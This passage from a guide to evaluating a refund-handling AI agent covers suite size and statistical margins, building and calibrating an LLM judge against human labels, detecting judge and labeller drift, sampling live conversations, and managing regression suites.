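The shop's first suite has 40 tasks in 20 pairs, each with one request the agent should grant and one it should refuse. That is enough while the agent is changing a lot. A rise in the pass rate from 40% to 70% is a clear gain, since the margin on the difference is about ±21 points. A rise from 70% to 80% could easily be due to chance, since the margin is about ±19 points. With 200 tasks, that margin would be about ±8. Comparing the two versions task by task would usually narrow all these margins.

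Labelling gives the shop another reason to extend the suite, because 200 labelled runs from only 40 tasks would include many near-repeats.

Of the 160 new tasks, 100 come from real requests, so that the suite reflects what customers ask for. *Trace2Eval* (2026) similarly turns users' sessions with coding agents into tasks and periodically adds new ones. The sessions it selects keep much of the variety of real requests, while SWE-bench consists mostly of programming and bug fixing.

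Another 40 tasks cover rare combinations, such as an angry customer with a final-sale item and two earlier complaints. hamel.dev recommends listing the ways requests vary and writing roughly 20 combinations by hand before having a model produce more and turn them into messages. These tasks can't show how common a failure is, so the shop reports their results separately.

The last 20 tasks test partial refunds for damaged goods, which the agent can't yet issue. Eval-driven development works well here because the shop can decide the correct amounts before the agent attempts the tasks.

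### Building a judge against labels

Once the shop has 200 labelled runs, it can start on the consent judge, which can take a lot of work. Rosset and colleagues report that one expert ran 32 experiments over three weeks to develop the Universal Verifier, the judge for web agents, measuring each version against human labels. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7. The finished judge has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts.

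The expert's biggest improvements came from reading the judge's mistakes and finding a general rule behind them. Early versions of the judge failed runs over trivial points, such as an agent inferring without proof that most Coursera courses are free to audit. The expert then added a rule separating minor faults from critical ones.

The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could do the same work. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, the judge's code with all the prompts removed and the expert's design principles. The agent could keep a change only if it raised kappa without increasing the share of failed runs that the judge passed. A second agent checked that the first didn't copy test examples into the prompts.

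The agent reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, or 5% of the expert's time. Rosset and colleagues describe this as roughly 70% of the expert's quality, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. Both figures overstate the agent's own contribution, since it started with the expert's code and principles and mostly made small adjustments for individual failures. A newer model might do better.

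The agent was more useful when it started from the expert's finished prompts, which it improved. Over 11 rounds it kept four changes, rolled back six, and spent one round measuring the judge again without changing it. The repeat measurement showed that an earlier good result had been partly luck, and the agent then reinstated a change it had rejected two rounds before. The limit on false passes was also sensitive to chance. The agent rolled back some changes because the false-pass rate on the process score reached 5.9% or 8.8%. These rates are only two and three of 34 failed runs, so one more false pass could decide whether the agent kept a change.

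The shop should do the same, with a person reading the mistakes and writing the main rules before an agent adjusts the wording. It should measure each promising version several times and keep one set of labels that no version has influenced. The Universal Verifier agreed with people at a kappa of about 0.7 on the runs used to develop it, but agreed less on other runs.

When the shop sets a target for the judge, it has to account for a difference in terminology. On hamel.dev, a failed run counts as "positive", so the true positive rate there is the refund judge's specificity, and the true negative rate is the judge's sensitivity.

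After correcting the score, the shop may find that it has too little data. The refund judge's margin is about ±14 points, for example, so the shop can't tell whether the agent succeeds 70% or 80% of the time. It then needs more runs and labels, or a decision that requires less precision.

### Adding step grading and sampling live runs

hamel.dev recommends checking whether the agent met the customer's goal before grading its steps. Developers can then sort the failed runs in a table, with a row for the last stage that went right and a column for the first that went wrong. In the guide's example, an agent that queried databases failed 12 times between writing a query and running it, but only twice between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. If 30 of the refund agent's 50 failures came between opening the order and deciding on the refund, its developers would know to look at dates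 and prices without paying for a step judge. Step grading becomes worthwhile when the failures are too many to read or the table doesn't suggest a cause.

After release, the guide suggests reviewing 10 to 20 conversations a week, and at least 100 fresh ones in each larger review, typically every two to four weeks. Some should always be chosen at random. The shop will also want to read the conversations behind complaints, but customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received. If the agent issues refunds after the deadline in 2% of conversations, reading 15 random ones a week gives a 70% chance of seeing at least one case within four weeks. A program that checks every refund's date would find them all, so people should spend their time on failures that programs can't detect.

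When a live conversation reveals a new kind of failure, the shop writes a task for it. The new task starts at stage 2, and its reference and graders need the same checks as those of the original tasks.

### What sends the team back

| What changed | Return to | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Stage 1 | Read fresh runs, rerun the suite and test the judge on the new agent's runs |
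| The judge's model or prompt | Stage 6 | Regrade the labelled runs, and regrade earlier versions of the agent before comparing scores |
| The agent passes nearly every task | Stage 2 | Write harder tasks and move the passed ones to a regression suite |
| The policy | Stage 2 | Revise the affected tasks, references, labels and rubrics |
| The labeller's standard | Stage 5 | Relabel a sample of old runs and clarify the rubric |

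Suppose the shop extends its refund window from 30 days to 60. The customer with the 45-day-old kettle should now get a refund, so an agent that followed the new policy would fail if graded against the old reference. The shop has to find every task with an item between 31 and 60 days old. It can keep its consent labels, because what counts as a customer's agreement hasn't changed.

*A changed judge.* Suppose a new judge model disagrees with the old one on 9 of the 90 held-out runs, correcting three old mistakes and making six new ones. If the two judges were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time by chance, so the shop would need more labeled runs to choose between them.

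A provider can change a judge without telling its users. If the live success rate then falls, the shop won't know whether the agent got worse or the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the current judge regrades at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so any lasting change in the gap between the judge's grades and the labels must come from the judge.

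Testing for a change every week makes false alarms likely over time. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied to new data each week, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. In Li's experiments, a common method that repeats a test on the most recent results raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

Li's method works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with a notional stake of 1 and multiplies it after each regraded item by

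1 + λ × (usual gap − observed gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past results only. This version is a bet that the judge has become harsher, and a second version with the sign reversed is a bet that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that a stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. Running both bets therefore keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the shop checks.

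A separate monitor tracks the live scores. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the live alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. Li tested this on ratings of written answers. The method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When a stricter prompt changed the judge's scores, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of summaries.

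These were text ratings, so detection could be slower for agent runs, where each label costs more. The method can also miss a loss of accuracy, because an unchanged judge can make more mistakes on a new agent's runs while its verdicts on the old anchors stay the same. A new agent model therefore still requires fresh labels. If the judge and the agent change at once, the method detects only the change in the judge, so the shop should check the agent again after recalibrating.

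A labeller's standards may also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, though the importance they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed fairly stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen also tuned a model to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas, but its apparent improvement disappeared after they adjusted for changes in the ratings of the repeated idea.

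This is better evidence of inconsistency than of a shift in standards. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and adjusting for change with a single repeated idea adds noise. Research ideas are also harder to judge than consent to a refund. Still, the shop can check for a shift with little effort by mixing 20 old runs, unmarked, into each new batch of labels. If the head of customer service reverses several earlier verdicts in the same direction, the standard has probably changed. If the reversals go both ways, the rubric may be too vague.

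### Turning passed tasks into regression tests

Anthropic distinguishes *capability* tasks, which the agent still struggles with, from *regression* tasks, which it should pass nearly every time. Once the agent passes a capability task reliably, a team can move the task to a regression suite and run it continually to detect whether the agent has lost that ability.

A few passes aren't enough to justify moving a task into the regression suite. An agent with a 70% chance of success on a task has a 34% chance of passing three runs in a row. The task would then soon fail in the regression suite, although nothing had changed. The same agent has less than a 0.1% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, so the shop could require that instead. Even then, a task on which the agent has a 95% chance of success would qualify only 36% of the time.

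Moving passed tasks to the regression suite can lower the capability score even when the agent hasn't got worse. Suppose the agent passes 170 of the 200 refund tasks, or 85%, and the shop moves 120 of the passed tasks to the regression suite. The agent now passes 50 of the remaining 80, or about 63%. The shop should report the two suites separately and rerun the previous agent on the new capability suite to get a baseline.

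The regression suite also needs a rule for occasional failures. If the agent has a 99% chance of passing each of the 120 tasks, at least one will fail on about 70% of nights. The shop can rerun each failed task five times and investigate if it fails at least twice more. After a first failure, a task that still passes 99% of the time would trigger an investigation about 0.1% of the time, while one that had dropped to 50% would trigger one 81% of the time. For a serious failure, such as a refund to someone the agent never identified, an employee should read the run immediately.

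A suite that the agent nearly always passes can hide progress. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. The refund shop could add requests that involve several orders or a customer who changes their mind.

hamel.dev is more willing to retire tests that always pass, starting with expensive judges. Its advice depends on the cost of running a check and the harm it could prevent. A cheap program can run after every change even if it never fails, while an expensive judge of general answer quality might run every two weeks or not at all. A judge that looks for leaks of confidential information should still run before each release. By the same reasoning, the shop can run the regression suite's program checks every night and its consent judge before each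 release.
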